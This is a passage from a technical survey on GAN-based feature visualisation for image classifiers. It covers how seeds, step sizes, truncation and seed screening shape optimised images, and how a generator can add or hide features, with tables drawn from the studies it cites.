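*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) leaves the classifier out. Given two sets of medical images, such as those of healthy people and patients, its method learns which features the sets share and which belong to only one set, and swaps only the latter. It works in a StyleGAN2 feature space called F, which preserves more detail than W. The resulting pictures show how the two groups differ, whether or not a classifier responds to those differences. Feeding the pictures to a classifier would then test whether its score changes with those differences, using a generator built without that classifier.

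## Seeds, step sizes and stopping

The generator determines which pictures a search can reach. Within that range, the result of a run depends on its seed (the random code it starts from) and on how far the optimiser moves that code before stopping. With the same classifier and generator, some settings can return a slightly altered version of the first picture, while others can return something unlike any training example.

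### What the seed decides

The seed determines which peak of the class score lies uphill from the start, and so which kind of example the run is likely to reach, such as a single red pepper or green peppers on the plant. It also sets any features that don't affect the score, which may include the direction a mower faces or the background behind it.

Generators with a class label make this division easy to see. *Deep learning generates synthetic cancer histology for explainability and education* (Dolezal, Wolk and colleagues, 2023) describes StyleGAN2 models trained on microscope images of tumours. The seed determines roughly what the picture looks like, while the label moves it towards one type of tumour or another. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) reports that changing the class part of BigGAN's code often changes the kind of object,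 while changing the noise part affects properties such as pose and size.

If a search adds no noise and any noise inside the generator is fixed, the same seed always produces the same picture. All the variety in the results then comes from the seeds, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. A single run can't show whether a feature came from optimizing the score or was there from the start. A feature that appears with every seed is more likely to come from the classifier, although it may also come from the generator.

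More runs make it less likely that a given kind of example is missed. If a share $p$ of seeds leads to that kind, the chance that $n$ runs all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. If 5% of seeds lead to it, ten runs all miss it 60% of the time, and 50 runs all miss it 8% of the time. It takes 59 runs to bring the chance below 5%.

### The cardoon comparison

More seeds help only if they lead to different images. Nguyen and colleagues test this in the PPGN paper with the ImageNet class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant. They compare four groups of pictures: the nine training photographs with the highest class score, DGN-AM images from different seeds, random training photographs of cardoons, and PPGN images.

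Nearly all the DGN-AM images showed a close-up of a single plant against a green background, with only slight differences in the number of flowers and the viewing angle. They closely resembled the nine top-scoring photographs, which were about as uniform. The random photographs varied much more, and the images from PPGN, which uses a learned prior and a tiny amount of noise, came closer to that range. This comparison was made by eye, though the paper shows the same four groups for other classes.

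The resemblance makes sense because both groups consist of pictures chosen for a high score. The classifier may label a distant view of a field of cardoons correctly but give it a lower logit, and a DGN-AM run that started near such a view would tend to move away from it. The images therefore show only the highest-scoring part of what the classifier accepts as a cardoon.

DGN-AM's penalty on the code probably did not cause the convergence, because the researchers saw it again when they reproduced the method with the penalty set to zero. More probably, many seeds lead the optimiser up the same large peak. If so, agreement between runs shows that the optimiser finds this peak reliably, but it is not evidence that the classifier recognises only one composition.

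### How far a run moves

Three settings jointly control the distance between the seed and the result: the step size, the number of steps and the weight of the prior. Their effects are easiest to see for a single code number $z$ and a score with constant slope $g$. With step size $\eta$ and a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda z^2$, each step is

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,(g - \lambda z_t)$$

and after $t$ steps the code is

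$$z_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)^t z_0 + \big(1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^t\big)\frac{g}{\lambda}$$

The first term is what remains of the seed $z_0$, and the second is what the score has added. If $g = 1$ and $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1, 37% of the seed remains after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps almost none does, and every run ends at $z = 10$.

The seed can lose its influence even under a weaker prior. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and the same step size, 90% of the seed remains after 1,000 steps, but by then the score has added 95. A typical starting value in a Gaussian code is about 1, so the seed hardly matters. The runs have also moved far outside the range of codes the generator was trained on.

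Because real scores curve, runs on the same peak move closer together even without a penalty, while runs that start on different peaks can stay apart. In either case, a short run with small steps preserves more of each seed's character. Nguyen and colleagues note that the original DGN-AM settings, with few steps and a shrinking step size, gave high-quality images but did not let a long run travel from one peak to another.

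A search can also limit the distance directly. *A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model inversion attack that first searches StyleGAN2's codes and then adjusts the features between the generator's blocks. The attack keeps the sum of the absolute changes for each block within a fixed radius. In one test, removing this limit reduced the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigned to the right person only from 94.7% to 94.5%.

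Step sizes do not carry over from one generator to another. Wang and Ponce used the same evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, with the kind of generator used in DGN-AM and with BigGAN. The initial step, which sets how widely the candidate codes scatter, was 3.0 for the first generator, but BigGAN needed a value at least seven times smaller, between 0.06 and 0.4.

### Fifty seeds and 27 settings

DGN-AM's settings were chosen by eye. In their singing-voice study, Mishra and colleagues used a numerical measure instead. They retrained a published eight-layer classifier on French pop songs. It takes 1.6-second clips and misclassified 8.4% of the test data. The GAN was trained on a different collection of pop music.

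Mishra and colleagues maximised the value before the sigmoid because the sigmoid saturates. If a run maximises the sigmoid's output instead, saturation has the unintended effect of stopping it where the sigmoid flattens, however many steps the researcher has chosen. The value before the sigmoid has no upper limit, so they had to decide how high a value was enough.

They tried 27 settings, combining three step sizes (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001), three prior weights (the same values) and three run lengths (100, 500 and 1,000 steps). For each setting, they ran the search from 50 random codes. They also passed the classifier's training music through the network and kept the 50 excerpts with the highest scores. They reasoned that a good setting should produce examples whose scores are distributed like those of the top real excerpts. Much higher scores suggest unrealistic inputs, much lower scores suggest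 the search achieved too little, and a much smaller spread suggests a lack of variety.

They compared the two sets of scores with the Fréchet distance, the formula behind FID, applied to one number per example instead of thousands of features:

$$D = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + v_r + v_g - 2\sqrt{v_r v_g}$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $v_r$ are the mean and variance of the real excerpts' scores, and $\mu_g$ and $v_g$ are those of the generated examples' scores. The paper writes the variances as $\sigma$, which usually means the standard deviation, so the formula is easy to misread. The last three terms equal $(\sqrt{v_r} - \sqrt{v_g})^2$, the squared difference between the standard deviations.

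Suppose that the three best real excerpts score 6, 7 and 8, so their mean is 7 and their sample variance is 1. Three generated examples score 4, 6 and 8, with a mean of 6 and a variance of 4. Then

$$D = (7 - 6)^2 + 1 + 4 - 2\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 2$$

If the search overshoots and the generated examples score 20, 21 and 22, the distance is $14^2 = 196$.

The formula penalizes overshooting heavily but a lack of variety only lightly. Three identical examples that all score 7 have a variance of 0, so their distance is 1, which is better than the varied set's 2. In general, if all the generated examples are identical and have the right score, the distance is only $v_r$. The formula also uses only scores, so it cannot detect a fooling image whose score is realistic, and the GAN has to prevent such images.

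| Setting | Step size | Prior weight | Steps | Step size × steps | Distance $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 0.001 | 100 | 1 | 1.654 |
| Median | 0.01 | 0.01 | 500 | 5 | 35.880 |
| Worst | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,557.733 |

The fifth column helps to explain the ranking. The study used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each gradient so that no code number moves by much more than the step size in one step. The product of the step size and the number of steps is therefore roughly the furthest any code number can move. This limit is about one standard deviation of a random code with the best setting and about 100 standard deviations with the worst. Both settings have the same prior weight, so they differ only in step size and number of steps.

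With the best setting, the search raised the score effectively by making small changes to the GAN's first spectrogram. The median setting added more harmonic and high-frequency energy, in slightly unrealistic amounts. The worst setting produced almost empty spectrograms with peaks about ten times stronger than any in real music, and scores of up to 78. At a weight of 0.001, the prior was too weak to prevent this.

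The paper gives the scores for four seeds before the search, after maximising with the best setting and after minimising:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.5 | −0.94 | 1.55 | −3.47 |
| After maximising | 5.83 | 5.52 | 6.1 | 2.96 |
| After minimising | −6.23 | −7.21 | −6.45 | −6.36 |

Seed 4 gained about as much as seeds 1 and 2 but ended lower because it had started lower. With a fixed number of steps, the final score therefore depends partly on the seed. If each run stopped at a common score instead, low-scoring seeds would have to move further from their starting points and might lose more of their original character.

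The maximised examples had more harmonic content, less energy below the range of the human voice and fewer drum hits than the minimised ones, which had more bass and sharper percussion. Each pair started from the same seed, so these differences come from the direction of the search. The choice of distance has less support. The researchers compared spectrograms from two seeds under the three settings in the table and listened informally to the resynthesised sound, but left a proper listening test to later work.

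### Ways of choosing seeds

The simplest choice is to draw starting points at random from the generator's distribution. Kinds of example that the generator rarely produces may then never serve as starting points. The advantage is that the draws are made without using the classifier, so the failures stay in the sample.

Starting from the mean code gives steadier pictures but removes most of the variety, and artefacts can recur from run to run, as they did in the faces of Szabó and colleagues. StyleGAN's form of truncation is a compromise between a random draw and the mean. It replaces a code $w$ with

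$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the mean code and $\psi$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\psi = 1$ the seed is unchanged, and smaller values move it towards the mean.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) measured the effect for three collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). The study used StyleGAN2 to look for pictures that a classifier assigns to the wrong class. Two people then judged whether each of 25 pictures per setting was still a valid example of the intended class. The LPIPS columns show how different the valid pictures looked from one another.

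| Collection | Valid at $\psi = 1$ | Valid at $\psi = 0.6$ | LPIPS at $\psi = 1$ | LPIPS at $\psi = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 of 25 | 20 of 25 | 0.194 | 0.152 |
| Fashion MNIST | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 0.240 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 0.424 | 0.383 |

Truncation raised validity and reduced variety in all three collections, though with 25 pictures per setting only the gain in validity for digits is large. Lowering $\psi$ moves a seed towards the mean, which can change the evidence for a class as well as the realism of the picture. For some seeds, this made the classifier switch to another class without any further search. One generated digit was unrecognisable at $\psi = 1$ and acceptable to people at $\psi = 0.55$, but by then the classifier had changed its answer to the wrong digit.

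Starting codes can be screened by scoring them with the classifier before the search begins. Qiu and colleagues generate pictures from many random codes, apply random crops, resizing and flips to the pictures, and keep the codes for which the classifier is most confident of the target class. The random changes make a code less likely to pass because of one accidental arrangement of pixels. Screening avoids wasted runs, but it can exclude all examples of a particular kind.

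Suppose half of a generator's pepper images show a single fruit and half show peppers on the plant, and the single fruits score two standard deviations higher on average. If both kinds have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and the researcher keeps the top 10% of seeds, only about 1% of those seeds will show peppers on the plant. The results of the later search would then appear to be evidence that the classifier responds more strongly to single peppers in close-up, but the screening would already have removed nearly all the images of peppers on the plant.

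Selecting images after the search has a similar effect. To show the variety of PPGN's images, Nguyen and colleagues generated 2,000, discarded those with a class probability below 0.97, and picked 400 at random from the rest.

Merabishvili and colleagues required each seed to get the right class, a minimum confidence and a minimum margin over the runner-up. In one version of their method, they lowered $\psi$ step by step for each seed that failed until it passed. For digits, 12 of the 15 valid pictures that exposed an error came from these adjusted seeds, which tend to lie near the border between two classes. Such seeds are useful for finding errors but give a poor idea of a typical example. Lowering $\psi$ saved little work on CIFAR-10, where the method needed 255 seeds for 13 valid pictures, compared with 275 without truncation.

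The histology study by Dolezal and colleagues selects seeds without searching over codes, keeping only those for which the classifier's predictions match the generator's labels. For each seed, the generator produces one picture with each of two labels, and the classifier labels both. A seed is strongly concordant if both predictions match the generator's labels with a probability above 0.75, weakly concordant if both match but at least one falls short of that threshold, and non-concordant otherwise. The thyroid classifier returns a score from −1 to 1 instead of a probability, so its thresholds are −0.5 and 0.5.

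| Tumour and distinction | Strongly concordant | Weakly concordant | Non-concordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, two types of cancer | 31.1% | 27.0% | 41.9% |
| Breast, oestrogen receptor status | 25.9% | 10.0% | 64.1% |
| Head and neck, papillomavirus status | 33.6% | 23.9% | 42.6% |
| Thyroid, two patterns of gene activity | 41.2% | 36.2% | 22.6% |

The percentages refer to 1,000 seeds for each tumour. Dolezal and colleagues had a good reason to filter the seeds. Their training images were small tiles that inherited the label of a whole slide, so some tiles contained no trace of the labelled feature, and the GAN learned to generate those too. The filter favours seeds for which changing the label greatly changes the classifier's output. However, it discards cases where the generator and the classifier disagree, which were the majority for breast tumours and could reveal the classifier's errors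 or features that the generator has failed to learn.

The result also depends on the classifier. Four networks of different designs were almost equally good at the thyroid task, but the share of strongly concordant seeds ranged from 27.0% for ResNet18 to 42.6% for EfficientNet-B3. Still, about nine in ten of the seeds selected with the two smaller networks were also concordant for the study's main classifier. For a teaching session, an expert picked 46 of the 412 strongly concordant thyroid seeds by hand. Those pictures illustrate the distinction clearly, but they come from fewer than 5% of the original 1,000 seeds.

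### Searching with scores alone

All these choices also arise when the classifier provides scores but no gradients. With DGN-AM's generator, measuring the slope one code number at a time would take 4,096 extra pictures per step. XDream, which Xiao and Kreiman evaluated, uses a genetic algorithm instead. It generates a picture from each of 20 random codes, records the scores and uses the better codes to propose 20 new ones. It repeats this for 500 generations, or 10,000 pictures.

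Although XDream was built for neurons, Xiao and Kreiman also tested it on artificial networks, where they could compare its pictures with every photograph in ImageNet. For CaffeNet's "goldfish" logit, the best of 10,000 random photographs scored 30.67 and the best of all 1.4 million scored 40.55. XDream's picture scored 72.42, with most of the rise in the first 300 generations.

The researchers repeated the test on 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks, including some much deeper than CaffeNet and one trained on scenes. XDream's pictures typically scored higher than the best photograph in all but two of the 28 layers, the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. The method therefore works without gradients and on networks other than the one that supplied the generator's codes. But the distance in the singing-voice study penalises scores far above that of any photograph.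 For the goldfish, the gap of about 32 points would by itself add roughly 1,000 to $D$. XDream's results measure how well it finds high scores, not whether the pictures help anyone understand the unit.

Two optimisers that estimate the slope from sampled scores did worse than the genetic algorithm in CaffeNet's early and middle layers, but better in its later layers and on the class scores of Inception-ResNet-v2. With added noise like that of real neurons, the genetic algorithm was at least as good as both. A classifier's scores are normally free of noise, so the alternatives are worth trying when the target is a class score.

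Xiao and Kreiman also tried ten different sets of random starting codes. The final scores differed by less than 10% (one standard deviation), and the pictures were similar but not identical. They then moved in a straight line through the latent space from one result to another. In the later layers, the pictures halfway scored lower than those at either end, although still higher than most photographs. The good codes therefore form separate groups or a curved region, and averaging the codes from several runs may give a worse example than any single run.

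Starting the search from a unit's 20 best ImageNet photographs, instead of from random codes, raised the final score in the later layers. The size of the gain depended heavily on how the researchers had converted the photographs into codes, and someone who already has the best 20 of 1.4 million photographs has less need to search. Starting from the 20 worst or 20 middling photographs worked about as well as starting from random codes.

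A higher score can also come from a less realistic generator. Wang and Ponce ran ten searches per unit in each of two generators: BigGAN and the kind used in DGN-AM, whose pictures look more like textures than objects. The DGN-AM kind consistently reached higher scores with both gradient and evolutionary searches, even for units in the final classification layer. Comparing scores across generators is therefore a poor way to judge which pictures are more informative.

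### What a report must state

A seed number reproduces a picture only with the same software and random-number generator, so it is safer to publish the starting codes themselves. Reusing seeds across settings makes comparisons fairer, because differences between the settings can't come from different starting codes. Merabishvili and colleagues used the same seed lists for all their truncation settings and released them with the fixed noise settings, scripts and logs.

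| Part of the search | What to state |
|---|---|
| Classifier | exact weights, input size, cropping and colour scaling |
| Generator | exact weights, the layer or latent space searched, any class label, truncation and internal noise |
| Score | logit, log softmax or another objective, and the class or unit |
| Seeds | their distribution, number and values, and any screening, with its threshold and the share rejected |
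| Optimiser | its name and constants, the step size and any schedule, and the population size for an evolutionary search |
| Prior | the exact formula and weight, and any clipping, rescaling or limit on distance |
| Stopping | the number of steps or the rule, and whether the picture comes from the last step or the best one |
| Choice of settings | the values tried, and the measure or the people that decided between them |
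| Display | the number of runs, the number of pictures shown, how the researchers picked them, and the scores at the start and the end |

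## What the generator adds to the image and what it hides

The image mixes what the classifier responds to with what the generator tends to draw, and repeating the search with the same seeds and settings doesn't separate the two. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues warn that a powerful prior makes misleading images more likely, because a feature may come from the prior, from the network under study or from both. They add that their own generator surprised them by drawing unrealistic pictures when the classifier responded to such pictures, as shown by an experiment in the DGN-AM paper.

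### Classifiers trained on damaged photographs

DGN-AM's images often show whole objects with natural colours and sharp textures. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the generator makes every image look that way, whatever the classifier has learned. They trained three new classifiers with CaffeNet's architecture, each with 2,000 classes: the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and a damaged version of each. For one network, they cut every photograph in the damaged classes into quarters and rearranged the quarters at random. For another, they reordered the colour channels from red-green-blue to blue-red-green. For the third, they blurred the photographs.

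They then ran the usual search on both kinds of class, with the same generator as before. Images for the ordinary classes often had coherent objects, realistic colours and sharp detail, while those for the damaged classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, depending on the network. The researchers judged this by eye, but the differences are large.

The generator can therefore produce images unlike the photographs it was trained on, and the classifier's gradient is strong enough to make it do so. For each network, only the class changed between the two sets of images, so the damage in the second set must come from what the network had learned about those classes.

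The experiment is weaker evidence about the good-looking images. Each network had to tell an ordinary class from its damaged twin, so it had a strong reason to learn the very property that the researchers then looked for. An ordinary classifier has no such reason. Suppose that $p$ is the amount of pepper in a picture and $w$ runs from −1 for a cut-up pepper to 1 for a whole one. The logits might be

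$$S_{\text{whole}} = 4p + 2w, \qquad S_{\text{cut up}} = 4p - 2w, \qquad S_{\text{ordinary}} = 4p$$

where the first two belong to a network from the experiment and the third to a classifier that ignores wholeness. If the generator normally draws whole peppers, a search on $S_{\text{whole}}$ ends with a whole pepper and a search on $S_{\text{cut up}}$ with a cut-up one. A search on $S_{\text{ordinary}}$ also ends with a whole pepper, because nothing pushes $w$ away from the generator's default. The result looks the same as for $S_{\text{whole}}$, although this classifier contributed nothing to the wholeness.

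A network trained to give whole and cut-up peppers the same label would show whether the generator makes the peppers whole. If the images for that network still showed whole peppers, the wholeness would come from the generator. The 2016 experiment did not include such a network. It also altered properties of the entire picture, so it provides little evidence about particular content such as the grass under a mower.

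The result also doesn't automatically carry over to other generators. Wang and Ponce cite it as evidence that a DGN-AM generator can go beyond its training data, but they are unsure how far BigGAN can. When they had both generators reconstruct random photographs, the DGN-AM generator did so much more faithfully, while BigGAN tended to produce an object whatever the photograph showed.

### Standard views and copied photographs

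The split-class experiment described earlier comes closer to testing content. Nguyen and colleagues put the photographs with standard views, such as entire buses and standing dogs, into classes of their own, and the search then produced those views for the new classes. The images for the classes with the remaining photographs looked much like the earlier ones. The table gives the share of standard views in the original training photographs.

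| Classes that the researchers split | Share | Classes whose images often showed a standard view | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

The researchers concluded that the method reflects what a unit has learned, and that an image lacks a standard view because the photographs the unit learned from are diverse. This is convincing for the five split classes, because the same generator drew both the whole buses and the partial ones. But the conditions were unusually favourable. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 photographs, so 2% is only about 26. The researchers added altered copies to bring every new class up to about 1,300, so the classifier was trained repeatedly on the same few buses. It may have learned them in more detail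 than a classifier normally learns a class.

A generator could also produce a convincing image by reproducing a photograph from its training data. In the reviews released by NIPS (2016), which accepted the DGN-AM paper, one reviewer found it unclear how far the method merely retrieved training images or slight variations of them. The paper addresses this concern with a search for the closest training photograph, which found no sign of copying.

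That search covered only photographs of the target class. In terms of distance, this is an easier test to pass than searching all 1.3 million photographs, which could only find an equally close or closer match, although Nguyen and colleagues call it much harder. Still, the search compared both pixels and CaffeNet's features, which makes it unlikely that the generator copies whole photographs. It cannot rule out that the generator reuses parts, such as a typical lawn or lampshade, and such a part is enough to mislead someone about what the classifier responds to.

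### Four classifiers, similar pictures

Li and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they tested four ImageNet classifiers to choose one for BigGAN-AM, which searches for a class embedding that works with many noise codes. The classifiers were AlexNet, Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes to pixels. The figures below come from the large-region version of the search, with 30 classes and five runs per class.

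| Source of the pictures | FID | Inception accuracy | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 46.85 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Inception-v3 | 31.62 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.23 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 43.65 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| BigGAN's original embeddings | 31.36 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

Inception-v3 did much better on FID and accuracy, but both measures rely on an Inception network, so using Inception-v3 to guide the search in effect optimised the images for the test. Li and colleagues found no substantial difference by eye between the pictures from the four classifiers and chose AlexNet because it was the fastest.

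If the pictures hardly change when the classifier does, they reveal little about what is peculiar to any one classifier. The classifiers may respond to largely the same things because they learned from the same photographs, or the generator may fill in so much of each picture that it hides real differences between the classifiers. Comparing the pictures can't show which explanation is right, but the second becomes more plausible as the generator gets stronger. BigGAN-AM adjusts only 128 numbers and averages over random noise codes, so a classifier has far less control over the picture than in DGN-AM, which adjusts 4,096 numbers.

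The choice of classifier did affect the images somewhat. Images made with the robust ResNet-50 had better FID and accuracy than those made with the ordinary one, and the gap was wider in another version of the search (an FID of 41.74 against 52.01). Neither network is used to compute these measures, so the explanation for Inception-v3's advantage does not apply. BigGAN can also generate images that classifiers disagree about. Reznik and colleagues found many by searching for disagreement directly, whereas Li and colleagues maximised one classifier's score at a time. Searching for disagreement is probably the better way to learn how two classifiers differ.

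Another NIPS reviewer raised a related objection in 2016. Nguyen and colleagues had found no correlation between an image's activation and how recognisable it was, so the reviewer asked why producing more recognisable images should count as understanding the classifier better. The altered-image experiment partly answers this, because the images changed in the right way when the classifier was changed. Li and colleagues' observation strengthens the objection for BigGAN.

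### What a GAN leaves out

A generator can also hide a feature, because the search can't show a response to something the generator can't draw, as in the three-pixel example. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied what GANs trained on photographs of bedrooms and churches fail to draw. They used a segmentation network to label every pixel in 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 real ones with one of 336 kinds of object, then compared the area each kind covered.

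The church generator drew too few people, cars and fences. Among the bedroom generators, WGAN-GP drew too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN matched the real photographs on these, but still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. Bau and colleagues also summarised all the differences in one number, using the FID formula with object areas in place of Inception features. This number was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, compared with 5.57 between two samples of real bedroom photographs. Newer GANs therefore omitted less, but still differed from the photographs by more than chance would explain.

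An object that is rare in random pictures may still be within reach of a search, so Bau and colleagues also tried to reconstruct photographs that contain the missing objects. Inverting a whole generator is difficult, and a poor reconstruction might only mean that the inversion had failed. They therefore split the generator into early layers $g$ and later layers $G_f$, so that

$$G(z) = G_f(g(z)), \qquad \operatorname{range}(G) \subseteq \operatorname{range}(G_f)$$

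The range of the generator's later layers, meaning the set of all pictures they can produce, includes everything the full generator can produce and perhaps more. A picture outside that range is therefore one the full generator can't produce either. The inversion method starts from a trained network's guess at the code, then adjusts the intermediate features until the output matches the photograph as closely as possible. It reconstructed pictures that the GAN itself had made almost perfectly, so failures on real photographs are unlikely to come from the inversion.

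The reconstructions left the missing objects out entirely rather than blurring or deforming them. A large figure in front of a church disappeared, as did the parallel lines of a fence. The bedroom generator also replaced things it could not draw, turning a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

Both failures are hard to notice in an optimised image. If a church classifier responds to fences, a search with this church generator may return a church that looks complete, with no sign that a fence is missing. A search with the bedroom generator might return a bed for a classifier that responds to white tablecloths, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the classifier responds to beds.

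Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM's images of hidden units with those from their earlier method, which starts from averaged photographs and uses hand-written priors. The two methods often gave similar results, and DGN-AM's colours and textures were more realistic. But its generator produced poor images of the faces of people and other animals, so the older method was a better guide to units that respond to faces.

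### Later measurements

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, measured what BigGAN-deep misses in each ImageNet class. They replaced the whole training set with generated pictures, trained a ResNet-50 on them and tested it on real photographs. Its accuracy was 42.65%, compared with 73.09% for the same network trained on photographs. It did not recognise a single test photograph in four classes (balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula), so this generator is a poor choice for finding out what a classifier looks for in those classes.

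The researchers repeated the test with different amounts of truncation, which limits the size of the noise numbers:

| Pictures used for training | Accuracy on real photographs | Inception score of the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep, threshold 0.2 | 5.11% | 339.06 |
| BigGAN-deep, threshold 0.5 | 15.66% | 316.31 |
| BigGAN-deep, threshold 1.0 | 39.07% | 214.64 |
| BigGAN-deep, threshold 1.5 | 42.65% | 109.39 |
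| Real photographs | 73.09% | 331.83 |

With the tightest limit, the pictures had a higher Inception score than real photographs, yet a network trained on them recognised almost nothing. They are easy to classify but cover only a small part of what each class looks like. A search that stays among short codes to get attractive pictures is likely to miss much of each class too. Artefacts that mislead the network in training can also lower its accuracy, so the test does not measure only what the pictures leave out.

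Newer GANs cover more of the range of real pictures. This is usually measured by recall, the share of real pictures that lie close to at least one generated picture in a network's feature space. For ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists a recall of 0.28 for BigGAN-deep, 0.53 for StyleGAN-XL and 0.57 for the diffusion model DiT-XL/2. At 64 by 64 pixels, *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) reports 0.59 for its own GAN, 0.48 for BigGAN-deep and about 0.63 for many diffusion models. The best GANs nearly match diffusion models on this measure. BigGAN leaves a much larger gap, which studies that still use it could reduce by switching to a newer GAN.

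Recall can overstate how much of the real data the generator covers, however, because one generated picture may lie close to many real ones. *CADMA* (2026) demonstrates this with artificial data in seven clusters. The researchers gradually moved the generated points from six clusters into the seventh, which lowered the true coverage from 1 to 1/7. The standard recall measure was wrong by 0.206 on average, while their measure, which pairs each generated point with at most one real point, was wrong by 0.019.

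These figures all describe randomly generated pictures, but a search can reach codes that random draws almost never produce. When Li and colleagues continued training a smaller BigGAN, its parachute pictures degraded into plain blue sky, but optimised embeddings still produced parachutes. Pictures from both the original and the optimised embeddings got worse as training went on, so part of the loss lay in the generator. Poor recall therefore suggests that a feature may be out of reach, and a reconstruction test like that of Bau and colleagues checks this more directly.

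Even a generator with high recall may miss a feature that is important to the classifier if the feature occupies only a few pixels. *Explaining in Style* points out that standard GAN training does not depend on the classifier. The generator may therefore not represent the features that the classifier uses.

Diffusion models have gaps as well. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared real photographs with pictures that four such models made from the photographs' captions. The comparison used 32,000 visual concepts extracted automatically from another network's features. Bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents were much too rare in the generated pictures, while wood-textured backgrounds and palm trees were much too common. The excesses matter as much as the gaps, because a palm tree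 in an optimised image may be there only because the generator tends to produce them.

### Controls for the generator's influence

Each of the following controls changes one part of the search and keeps the rest fixed.

| Control | What stays the same | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised pictures | generator and seeds | what the search changed |
| Second classifier | generator, seeds and settings | what depends on the particular classifier |
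| Untrained classifier | generator, seeds and the classifier's architecture | what appears without any learning from photographs |
| Second generator | classifier and class | what survives a change of prior |

The easiest control is to look at the unoptimised pictures, since every search starts from one. If 45 of 50 starting pictures contain grass and 46 of the 50 pictures optimised for the mower class do, the search added almost none, and the grass more likely came from the generator or its label than from the classifier. If only 10 of the starting pictures contain grass, the search did add it. Li and colleagues published a comparison of this kind, showing hotel rooms and quilts made from the same noise codes.

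A high final score can also partly reflect a high starting score. Wang and Ponce found that, before any optimisation, BigGAN's images drew stronger responses in monkeys' visual cortex than images from DGN-AM-type generators.

This control can mislead in both directions. If the starting picture already contains grass, the search may not add any, even if the classifier responds to it. The search may also add grass only because the generator can't draw a mower without it. Searching for a lower score from the same seed, as Mishra and colleagues did for singing, helps with the first problem. If the grass disappears as the score falls, the score depends either on the grass or on something the generator changes along with it.

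The comparison by Li and colleagues and the altered-image experiment are both published examples of using a second classifier, and the contrast between them shows how to choose one. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs may produce similar images for either of the reasons given above. Classifiers with a known difference are more informative because their images should differ in a predictable way. Similar architectures also help, since different ones often need different search settings, and the effect of those settings could look like a difference in what the classifiers have learned.

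A classifier with random weights has learned nothing about mowers, so if a search on its "lawn mower" output produces a natural-looking scene, the natural look comes from the generator. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes a search of this type, which used a genetic algorithm and a GAN trained on ImageNet photographs to picture what units in an untrained network respond to most strongly. The paper examines the units rather than the generator's influence. Szabó and colleagues came closer to a control when they reversed a channel's largest weights. With enough weights reversed, the search could not leave StyleGAN2's average face, so a believable face can appear when the classifier contributes almost nothing.

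The idea of using an untrained classifier as a routine control for class images is an inference from these two cases, not an established procedure. Random weights may give much smaller or larger gradients than trained ones, and a search that barely moves the code shows only what the seed looked like. The step size should therefore be adjusted until both searches move the code about equally far.

Wang and Ponce made the most thorough use of a second generator. They used both BigGAN and a DGN-AM-type generator to search for images that activate the same neuron, or the same unit in an artificial network. In one case, the DGN-AM-type generator produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass. The neuron responded about equally to both images, and the creature's neck had the same curved edge as the surface. Someone who saw only the BigGAN image might have concluded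 that the neuron responds to birds.

The pattern held more generally, but weakly. Wang and Ponce mapped which regions of the images best predicted each neuron's response. Maps from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 when they came from the same recording site and 0.004 when they came from different sites. Overall image similarity was 0.414 for the same site and 0.397 for different sites. Agreement between generators is thus easier to find in small local features than in whole images. Units in artificial networks gave the same result, so the control also suits classifiers.

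Both generators learned from ImageNet, so this control would not detect a tendency they share, such as drawing mowers on lawns. A method without a generator avoids that weakness, so the pixel-level images that Szabó and colleagues placed beside their StyleGAN2 faces are a useful check.

Photographs can serve the same purpose. Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM's images of hidden units in a scene classifier with earlier results from a method that covers one patch of a real photograph at a time and records where this lowers the unit's response. The two methods mostly agreed. For one unit that responded to television screens, DGN-AM's images also showed people on the screens, which the researchers took as more information about the unit. The people could equally have come from the generator, if the photographs it learned from often show people on screens. Comparing the unit's responses to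 blank screens and to screens showing people would help to decide between these explanations.

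## When a high score does not show what the classifier uses

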